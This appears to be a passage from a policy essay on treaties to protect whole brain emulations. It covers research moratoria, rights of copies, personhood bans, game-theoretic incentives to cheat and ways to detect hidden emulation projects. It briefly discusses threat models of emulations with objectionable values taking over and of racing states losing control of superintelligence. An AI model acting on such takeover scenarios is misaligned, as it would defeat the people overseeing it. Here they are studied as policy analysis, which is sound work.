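One response is not to start the research. In a 2003 warning quoted by Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered to have mental deficits. He argued that no ethics committee in a democracy would approve creating such infants, and that the machines could suffer from similar defects but would have no representative on any committee.

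In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The ban would apply to machines of every design, so it would cover emulations. He argued that nobody yet knows which systems would suffer, and that people can copy software so quickly that one mistake might cause enormous suffering before anyone recognised it. Researchers would study suffering in the meantime, and governments could refine the ban, extend it or lift it early depending on the findings.

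The word "knowingly" would cause trouble in a treaty, because a laboratory director who accepts the biological theory doesn't believe that the work risks creating consciousness, however detailed the brain model becomes.

Sandberg had already made the main argument against waiting. He told Live Science that reasoning alone won't resolve whether software can suffer, and that scientists may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. If so, a moratorium would prevent scientists from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. By contrast, the *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, holds that people must answer questions about moral status "before, not after, the technology matures".

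Sandberg's experiment might not settle whether an emulation has feelings. Hanson points out that a faithful emulation would claim to have them either way, because it would behave as the original person does. Its claims might still change public opinion, which could matter more to a government than proof.

Bradley and Saad also favour delay, but until the ethical problems are resolved rather than until a fixed date. However, they doubt that abstaining is realistic and suspect that the chance to abstain may not last. A fixed date like Metzinger's is easy to write into a treaty, but the delay would then end even if nobody had learned to detect suffering, unless the parties agreed to renew it.

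### Rights and the problem of copies

States that agreed emulations can suffer would still have to decide what rights emulations have. Gizmodo's article lists rights that its writer first proposed in 2010, including rights not to be shut down, experimented on or altered against one's will, and a right to conceal one's mental states. The table covers five of the rights an agreement would most likely address.

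| Right | What it would guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nobody may delete the emulation or leave it switched off against its will | Someone must pay for the computing, perhaps forever |
| Control over copying | Nobody may copy it without its consent, and it may perhaps copy itself | One person could become a large population |
| Ownership of hardware | It owns, or has a secure legal claim to, the machine it runs on | Each new copy needs a machine or must share one |
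| Running speed | It may run fast enough to deal with people outside the computer | A state could isolate it by slowing it down, without deleting anything |
| Political representation | It has a vote, or someone with authority to speak for it | Nobody knows how many votes a set of copies should have |

Familiar rights are based on the assumption that a person can't be in two places at once. Sandberg asks whether a contract binds both copies after one party is duplicated. Suppose an emulation owes a bank $100,000 and then copies itself. If each copy owes the full amount, the bank gains a second debtor without lending any more money. If only the original owes it, the emulation can move its savings to the copy and let the original go bankrupt. Marriage, inheritance and responsibility for past crimes raise similar questions, and an inactive backup makes them harder because it may wake up years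 later and claim its share.

Voting is the clearest case. In a town of 10,000 voters, one rich resident could become a majority by making 10,000 copies. If every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most computers can win elections, but if all the copies share one vote, each has almost no influence, even after decades of separate life. Restricting copying by law would limit what people may do with their own minds. Bostrom and Shulman see the same conflict in welfare payments, since a country that guaranteed everyone an income would soon have to regulate the creation of new claimants.

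Countries could set different voting rules for copies of an emulation, but emulations could move between countries as files. A country that gave every copy a vote would need to decide whether to admit 10,000 copies from a neighbour where they had shared a single vote.

### Two principles against discrimination

Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles that might serve as common ground:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of.
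- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

Some theories of moral status could support ranking an emulation above or below a biological person with the same mind. Mary Ann Warren holds that babies and pets have a higher status than their abilities alone would give them, because of their relationships with other people. Shelly Kagan argues that what a being could easily have been also counts, so a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities.

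Bostrom and Shulman also say that equal status doesn't mean equal treatment. The ease of copying digital minds may justify different rules on their reproduction. A state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. They add that governments may have to narrow the principles to make them politically acceptable.

The bigger difficulty is that both principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience. A government that accepts the biological theory could sign them sincerely and still owe emulations nothing, because in its view emulations have no experience. States would first have to agree on whether emulations are conscious, and the principles don't help them do that.

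### Laws that deny personhood to software

Some US states have already barred artificial intelligence from legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, plants or nonhuman animals. Most national governments have not needed such a ban, because their law recognises as persons only human beings and the organisations or other entities it specifically names.

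Neither state's legislature mentioned brain emulation, and the wording could support two readings. On the simpler reading, the ban applies because an emulation is artificial and intelligent. The surgeon's lawyer would argue that she was a person before the scan, survived it, and isn't asking Utah to grant her anything new. Bostrom and Shulman, who compare such survival to waking from a coma, would agree that she survived. A court that followed them would protect emulations of particular people, but not Emma, who isn't an emulation of any particular person. It would also have to explain what happens when the biological original is still alive.

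UNESCO's member states took a similar position in its non-binding 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, agreeing that AI systems should not have legal personality. The text broadly describes AI systems as ones that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, which a human emulation would certainly do. The drafters wanted to stop companies from blaming their machines for harm, and probably weren't thinking of uploaded people. Still, a treaty that gave emulations rights of their own would need an exception to the recommendation.

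### What would count as a breach

A treaty would need a way to decide which programs it covers. Linssen and Koene doubt that a single score could measure how faithful an emulation is. The 2008 roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from whole populations of neurons down to individual molecules, and engineers must also choose how finely to divide time and how precisely to store each number. Small errors may combine unpredictably. Linssen and Koene recommend legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests that compare an emulation's skills and behaviour with the original's. Such tests could show that a program thinks like a particular person, but not that it feels anything.

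The parties would also have to agree on how to count identical runs of the same life. Kent asks whether running a life many times is many times as valuable as running it once, or about equally valuable because there is only one life, lived in an unusual way. The same question applies to harm. If the company in country C had run the surgeon's thousand copies identically, Bostrom and Shulman would count a thousand times the suffering, while another government might count one victim and set the penalty for harming one person.

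Suppose a treaty forbids "causing suffering to an emulation", and one party accuses another of running 500 emulated mice without virtual painkillers. The accused government lets inspectors into the laboratory, and they confirm that there are 500 models, that each reproduces a mouse's brain in great detail, and that the pain circuits were active all week. The government accepts all of their findings but denies any breach, because it holds that software can't suffer.

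Bostrom and Shulman observe that a lack of clear, objective standards for what counts as a breach already hinders some treaties. They hope that trustworthy AI could one day judge disputed facts neutrally. Such an AI could establish whether a laboratory had switched off the painkillers, but in this case both governments already agree that it had. They disagree about whether anything was in pain, and without an accepted test for pain, the accuser cannot prove a violation.

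## Why breaking an agreement could pay

A government may accept that emulations can suffer, sign a treaty to protect them, and still break it if unprotected emulations would make the country much richer or stronger than its rivals. Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that unprotected emulations could give a country this advantage, and that one permissive country might lead the rest to drop their rules.

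### What free copying and deletion would be worth

Shulman notes that people are tired, bored or distracted for much of the day and get nothing done while they sleep. An employer could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the moment when it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short job. After each job, the employer would delete the copy and use its computing power for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations.

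Training could bring larger gains because they would accumulate. A company could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, use the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. A treaty on research ethics would presumably forbid such experiments.

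Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist such treatment. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In an unregulated market, employers would keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covered the rent of its computer. Even a small productivity advantage would then let one group outbid the others for hardware.

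A government could ban the free copying and deletion of emulations at home, but the ban might be expensive. Shulman cites economic models in which an emulation economy doubles every few weeks. Suppose two countries start with equal output. One permits both practices and doubles its output every month, while the other forbids them and doubles its output every two months. After a year, the first economy has grown 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold, so the first is 64 times as large. At growth rates of 4 and 3 percent a year, the same gap would take about 430 years to open. The doubling times are invented, but they show that when growth is very fast, the cost of a ban can go from tolerable to dangerous.

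Shulman thinks other nations might abandon their regulations to avoid falling behind. If they didn't, the permissive country might spread its values as it grew, possibly by force. It might also be more willing to fight. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population, individuals who each faced a 90 percent chance of death would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

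The speed of growth is the weakest part of this argument. Oesterheld explains in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that growth might accelerate because, once one emulation exists and hardware is cheap, making another worker takes far less time than raising one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to a similar prediction about AI and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence isn't justified. Slower growth would weaken the pressure on other countries and give them more time to respond.

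### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that emulations could be very productive but doubts that this requires them to share values. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that knowledge into one mind. An employer who kept returning to a single saved state would lose much of this learning. Hanson also observes that shared values hold teams and firms together much better than they do nations, so he expects emulation groups to be somewhat larger than today's organisations but not to absorb whole civilisations.

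Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and die when it can no longer pay for its computing. He compares this to the situation of farmers, who for centuries starved if their land didn't feed them.

This is a good reply to the prediction about superorganisms, but it doesn't remove the competition between countries. The contract Hanson describes would end a life for lack of money, which a right to survival would forbid. A country that enforced such contracts could still outgrow one that guaranteed every emulation its computing time.

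The reply does suggest that some treaties would be easier to keep than others. If the rules required only consent in advance, a country that complied could keep most of the gains and would have less reason to cheat. But Bostrom and Shulman warned that a company can obtain consent from many emulations by copying one compliant volunteer, so the treaty that is easiest to keep may protect emulations least. A country that complied would also give up some gains, because a treaty that required informed consent would rule out scanning children. Oesterheld suggests that scanning children may become attractive, because they would adapt more easily to an emulation economy, and that this could favour "ruthless countries".

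### A lead that outlasts punishment

Most agreements rely on punishing a breach after it happens. Shulman and Armstrong, in an extended abstract on a possible AI arms race, argue that this could fail if the breach makes the violator strong enough to resist punishment. Other states can punish a country that violates a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly developed AI able to speed up its own improvement might "withstand later sanctions".

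Shulman and Armstrong base their argument on how much a short lead could be worth. The United States tested its first nuclear bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. If AI had made American research ten times faster during those years, the United States would have made forty years' worth of progress by the time of the Soviet test. They think a state is much more likely to be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely if it is many technological generations ahead rather than one.

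Their argument applies to any program that can replace people in almost every field, including AI research. A good human emulation would qualify, since copies of leading engineers could develop faster computers and better emulations. But they would have to be numerous or fast to accelerate research much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation running in real time would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a processor widely used for AI. At 20,000 H100s each, all the AI hardware in the world at the end of 2026, as projected in the essay, could run about 2,000 emulations, comparable to the staff of a large research institute. Emulations could run at perhaps five times human speed at most.

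The first human emulation therefore probably wouldn't give its owner an unbeatable lead unless computing had become far cheaper by then. Emulations of flies and fish, which are likely to arrive much earlier, can't do research. A state that mistreated them might learn some neuroscience sooner than its rivals, but it would still be as vulnerable to sanctions as before.

### A game between two states

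A simple game shows how the chance of escaping punishment affects the decision to comply. Two states have signed a treaty, and in each period both choose whether to comply or defect. The table gives State 1's payoff first.

| | State 2 complies | State 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the states play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns a state 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

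Repetition can change the result. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose each state complies until the other defects, and then defects forever. A state that always complies earns:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

A state that defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

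A state does at least as well by complying when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. This means a state will comply if it cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one.

Permanent retaliation is a severe punishment, and one false accusation would end the treaty for good. Milder punishments deter defection only if the parties are more patient. If the victim retaliates for one period and then forgives, a party gains by defecting at every *d* below 1. If the victim retaliates for two periods, *d* must be at least 0.62 to deter defection.

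Now suppose that a defector has a probability *q* of escaping punishment for good, either because nobody discovers the breach or because its lead has made it too strong to punish. If it escapes, it keeps earning 5. Otherwise it earns 1 in every later period, as before. Its average payoff in each later period is 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, so compliance requires:

3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*(1 + 4*q*) / (1 − *d*)

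This simplifies to *d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. For a patient state with *d* = 0.9, compliance fails once *q* exceeds about 0.44. If *q* is 0.5 or more, no *d* below 1 is enough to sustain compliance.

The condition also depends on the payoff to a lone defector. If that payoff is *T* instead of 5, the condition becomes *d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1).

| Lone defector's payoff (*T*) | Smallest *d* if punishment is certain | Largest *q* at which a state with *d* = 0.9 complies |
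|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | Any |
| 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0 |

A treaty can survive even if most cheats escape, provided the prize is small, but a patient state will forgo a very large prize only if punishment is certain. A prize that grows over time makes cheating even more attractive. If an escaped defector's payoff rose by 20 percent each period, then at *d* = 0.9 each later period would be worth more than the one before it (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If that growth never stopped, even a tiny chance of escape would make cheating worthwhile. No economy grows forever, but growth at Shulman's doubling times would still strengthen the incentive to cheat.

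A country can also have a low *d* even if its people aren't short-sighted. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that a governing party in the United States competes for the presidency every four years, which can lead it to make decisions that harm the country in the long run.

### Would a state want to win alone?

The game assumes that a state would rather defect alone than have everyone comply. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject this assumption for superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a race to build it could start a war between great powers, that the winner might lose control of the system, and that even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy in the winning country.

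In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma because neither state wants to race alone, but each would race if it expected the other to. If a state believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, it gets 10*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

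States that fear the same disaster can still distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10 percent.

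Roussel and colleagues let the cost of disaster vary instead of assuming that it is high. In their model, two states choose once whether to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if the winner has raced there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1 and the catastrophe costs *C*. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when:

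*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the chance that racing ends safely, 0.85. *P* is the chance that the rival wins when both states make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing speeds a state up. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1, *P* = 0.5), with *B* at 1.5, the threshold is about 1.6. Below it, both states race. A similar formula gives a second threshold of about 8.9, above which each state pauses even if the other races. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

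In two RAND publications, cooperation also depends on the risks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that states tend to accelerate development when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, states may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reports that cumulative dangers such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation when they are added to a race model.

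Some of the dangers of emulation are shared in this way. Shulman, drawing on Bostrom, mentions a takeover by emulations with objectionable values, and competition so fierce that it eliminates much of what makes life worth living. States that feared either outcome, or feared thieves running copies on stolen processor time, could have a selfish reason to keep a security treaty. A laboratory that runs emulations in pain creates no comparable danger for its own government, so in Roussel and colleagues' terms *C* would be close to zero, and evenly matched states competing for a large prize would race. The objection therefore supports security agreements much more than agreements on research ethics or rights.

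### Trade as a punishment

In the simple game, a state can punish a defector only by defecting too, but real states can also stop trading with it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how much losing trade would matter to a country that led in AI. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the others alone, because they can trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar change could give the United States about 70 percent.

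An embargo would hurt even the leading country, since no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips alone runs through many countries. Forethought gives an example in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader might accept that loss if its economy doubled every year or every week, because it would recover quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

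Sanctions should work best early, before a violator has a fast-growing economy of its own. An emulation workforce that needed 20,000 advanced chips per worker would be especially vulnerable to a chip embargo, unless the violator already made its own chips.

Forethought regards copying as a more serious obstacle to a lasting lead than lost trade. Countries that are behind can adopt the leader's inventions without repeating the research. To prevent this, the leader would have to restrict its own companies' sales as well as stop spies and hackers. A single stolen scan could give a rival the leader's best-trained worker, so poor emulation security would shorten the lead and make breaking the agreement less profitable. But the rival would catch up by running stolen copies, so the treaty would still have failed to protect the emulations.

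### If advanced AI comes first

Shulman's argument depends on emulations being the best workers available. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes a strong case that they won't be. At about $2 an hour for each chip, running one emulation would cost roughly $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost about $8,000, which is 40 times the cost of a senior professional paid $200 an hour. The same chips could run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

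These estimates are rough, and the author worked with an AI model that wrote most of the appendices with the detailed calculations. Hardware will also be cheaper by the time anyone can emulate a person. If it became a thousand times cheaper, an emulation would cost $40 an hour to run, less than the professional. But the price of running AI would fall too, and AI designers aren't restricted to copying a brain that evolved under biological constraints. The comparison with AI is the one that matters, and a tenfold error in the calculations wouldn't change its result.

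Oesterheld also finds it plausible that AI will come first and prevent an age of emulations. A country that banned free copying and deletion would then give up very little, because it could use AI for the same work. In the game, *T* would fall from 5 towards 3, and a treaty could survive even if many violators escaped punishment. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that competition will destroy emulation rules.

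According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the case for emulations is strongest in a world that has agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. If that agreement also kept AI from doing most skilled work, emulations might be the only skilled workers anyone could copy. A successful treaty on AI could therefore make a treaty on emulation harder to keep.

States may also want emulations for purposes other than cheap labour. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that emulations would be uniquely useful for studying disease and consciousness, because researchers could manipulate them like any other computer model without losing the biological realism of a brain. A health ministry might want emulated patients for drug trials, and an intelligence service might want a copy of a particular official to interrogate. AI can't fully replace a model of a specific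 brain. The gains from such projects would be limited and wouldn't grow by themselves, so ordinary sanctions could outweigh them if other states found out. But such a project could cause severe suffering with only a few emulations.

### The emulations have no seat at the table

All the payoffs in the game go to states. Emulations bear most of the harm when a state breaks a treaty on ethics or rights, but their suffering doesn't affect the payoffs unless a government chooses to count it.

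Retaliating in kind is a poor remedy for breaches of a research ethics treaty, because a state that abandons its own protections causes more emulations to suffer. The treaty would need a punishment that doesn't harm emulations, such as trade restrictions. Governments would have less reason to impose this punishment than to respond to the theft of their own scans, since they may lose nothing when emulations suffer abroad, and an embargo would cost their own companies money.

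States could keep a treaty and still neglect emulations. Suppose two governments agree to ban the theft of scans and the mass production of emulated soldiers, but allow employers to delete emulated workers after an hour. Both governments gain from the agreement and neither wants to break it, but the workers had no part in negotiating it.

Giving emulations political representation might help, but the pressures Shulman describes could lead to representatives who don't mind being deleted, even when the emulations they represent do. He imagines governments staffed by copies of a few trusted emulations, which could also form joint teams to inspect one another's countries. These emulations would suit the job partly because they would be willing to be deleted. Oesterheld likewise expects strong selection against emulations that refuse to make short-lived copies of themselves.

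## Why emulation research could be hidden, and how it might be detected

In the repeated game between two states, compliance depends on *q*, the chance that a defector escapes punishment. That chance would vary enormously between emulation projects. The first scan of a human brain would need an industrial plant that would be hard to hide from suppliers and satellites, but a country running a copy of somebody else's scan might need only computers it already owns.

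### From tissue to computer

An outsider might observe something at every stage of a project, but each observation also has an innocent explanation.

| Stage | What an outsider might observe | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | The transfer of a preserved brain | A study of dementia |
| Scanning | Bulk orders for microscopes; a very large new laboratory | Brain mapping for medicine |
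| Image storage | Huge purchases of disk drives | A cloud storage business |
| Reconstruction and running | Purchases of advanced chips; electricity use and waste heat | Training or running AI |
| Staff | Recruitment of specialists; scientists who stop publishing | Commercial secrecy |

Brain tissue is the part of a secret project least likely to reveal it. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres and fits in a small cool box, and brain banks routinely send samples to laboratories. The project also wouldn't need to implant electrodes in many patients, because it would have to infer how the cells behave from their structure, probably with methods that other laboratories had developed on worms, flies and fish.

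Scanning is much harder to conceal. At current speeds, scanning a whole human brain with electron microscopes within a decade would require about 30,000 microscopes, in facilities the size of semiconductor plants. Only a few companies make high-end electron microscopes, and people in the industry would hear about an order that large.

Better methods could shrink these facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues think improved electron microscopes might work ten times faster, which would reduce the number needed to about 3,000. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and light microscopes are common in biology departments. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (large ring-shaped machines that produce intense X-rays), has imaged tissue at a cubic millimetre a minute. A human brain would take a little over two years at that rate, and ten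 weeks at the rate planned for the next phase. These images are too coarse to show synapses, and nobody has tried to combine the two methods on a whole human brain. Still, a treaty that relied on counting electron microscopes could be obsolete before anyone finished a human scan.

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill 67 to 93 million drives of 30 terabytes each. But AI-based compression has shrunk some brain images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the number of drives to between 520,000 and 730,000. At 25 nanometres, with the same compression, about 33,000 to 47,000 drives would be enough. A laboratory could also delete each batch of images after tracing the neurons in it, so storage is a weak signal.

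Reconstruction once needed a large workforce. In the largest human sample so far, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that pace, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million working years, so reconstructing one is impossible unless software does nearly all the correcting. That software would mean that fewer people knew about the project.

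The specialists might still attract attention. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than about 5,000 people work in emulation and all the neighbouring fields. If several dozen of them changed employers and stopped publishing, their colleagues would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals.

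Detecting a brain-mapping project is easier than proving that it breaches an agreement, because the same microscopes can map a brain for dementia research or for emulation. A government could build the whole facility openly for dementia research, and the forbidden act might come years later, when someone loads the finished map onto a computer.

### How many chips a human emulation needs

Computing is difficult to monitor partly because nobody knows how much a human emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how much biological detail the model has to include.

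An H100, the AI processor used in the earlier cost estimates, has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dividing the roadmap's figures by 10¹⁵ gives the number of chips needed to run an emulation in real time.

| Level of detail in the roadmap | FLOPS | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Individual neurons that fire impulses | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
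| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 10 million |
| Chemical concentrations within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 million billion |

If the first row is right, a human emulation could run on a computer under someone's desk. The third row would require about a quarter of the world's AI hardware, which the projection quoted earlier puts at some 40 million H100s in total at the end of 2026. If either of the last two rows is right, no emulation is possible, secret or otherwise. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s quoted earlier falls between the second and third rows.

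An estimate based on memory requirements gives a similar number. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a brain's 86 billion neurons would require 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take roughly 16,000 to 32,000 of them, even if the arithmetic alone needed far fewer.

Real systems also fall short of their theoretical speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers ran a simplified network with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would have required 0.9 to 1.7 million processors, assuming speed increased in proportion to their number.

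A secret project may not need to run an emulation in real time. At the speeds in that experiment, an hour of an emulation's experience would take three to five days to compute. This would be useless to a company that wanted office work, but might be acceptable to a laboratory studying pain. More efficient software could further reduce the hardware needed. Most brain models update every neuron and synapse about ten thousand times a second, whereas event-driven models calculate only when a neuron fires, which can reduce the arithmetic about a hundredfold. A limit on chips would therefore restrict large emulated workforces much more effectively than it would protect a single emulation from abuse.

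### The fly that anyone could run

In September 2026 the public saw how quickly copies can spread once a brain map exists. The map covered 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, the British government's research funder. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the decade-long partnership that produced it. Software did much of the tracing, but people contributed the equivalent of 44 years of labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work.

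The project was never secret. The team first presented the map in October 2025, in HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The journal paper by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, appeared on 3 September 2026, and Google publicised it the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that by the following Monday, programmers were showing versions that played the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, counted hundreds of demonstrations before the end of the month.

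Some of the hobbyists' projects were unpleasant to watch. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* quotes a post in which the Doom project's programmer explained that damage in the game stimulates two of the model's dopamine cells. In a living fly, cells of this type help the animal learn to avoid things that have hurt it. Other people showed the simulated fly endless social media videos, and one Reddit user accused the hobbyists of torture.

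Mineault doesn't think the simulated flies are uploads or that they are conscious. The case against calling them uploads is strong. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. The programmer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it was trained on a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Other projects attached a separate learning program to the connectome or retrained the connections themselves, which makes the fly's own wiring largely irrelevant to the result.

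These facts show that the programs are poor copies of a fly. They don't by themselves prove that the programs feel nothing, but it would be surprising if such crude models felt anything when scientists aren't sure that living flies do. Webb also considers the model "unlikely to be sentient", but was uneasy about the lack of respect and asked what people would do with a connectome from a cat or a human baby.

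If a treaty against tormenting emulated insects had been in force that month, investigators would have known only about the hobbyists who posted videos. They couldn't have found others by looking for special equipment, because people run fly models on home computers. *A real fly brain*, a web page that uses an earlier map of a female fly, runs a network of 139,255 neurons in the visitor's browser.

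A human emulation would need far more hardware than that, but a thief who obtained the finished model would likewise skip the microscopes, the image storage and the years of tracing. An agreement would therefore have its best chance of stopping abuse during the first scan, or afterwards by guarding the file. Once the file was public, inspectors would have to look for an ordinary computer being used for something forbidden.

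### Do large projects leak?

Chomanski is more optimistic about detection. He proposes that emulations could pay competing agencies to protect them, then considers the objection that a laboratory might create emulations in secret. He replies that secrecy would hinder any system of protection. Creating an emulation would also take substantial resources and many staff, and the more people a project involves, the harder it is to keep secret. Agencies looking for customers would have a reason to invent ways to find hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use.

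Emulated animals can't hire anybody, so Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give employees and investigators a financial reason to report abuse. He recognises that they would also profit if the abuse continued.

His argument works well for the first human scan but less well for a copy. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would use 14 megawatts before cooling, enough to reveal an undeclared building. But the AI company xAI has assembled 100,000 H100s in one cluster, and an emulation using a fifth of them might not change the site's power use, because the same chips would otherwise be running AI. Power use would also be unlikely to reveal a fly emulation on one graphics card, which uses less power than a kettle.

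Large staffs don't always leak quickly either. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet government was also one of the treaty's three depositaries. Around the same time, it began greatly expanding its own biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which also did genuine pharmaceutical work. The programme's military and civilian branches came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

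In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The next year, the United States publicly raised the possibility of a treaty violation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A party could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

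The decisive leak came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American officials then pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 they were allowed to visit several sites. They saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with vaccine research, but their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

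The project did leak, as Chomanski would predict, but only after running for more than fifteen years, and no serious punishment followed. An emulation programme could be much smaller. Mistreating emulations also wouldn't make people nearby ill, so there would be no outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk to draw attention to the programme.

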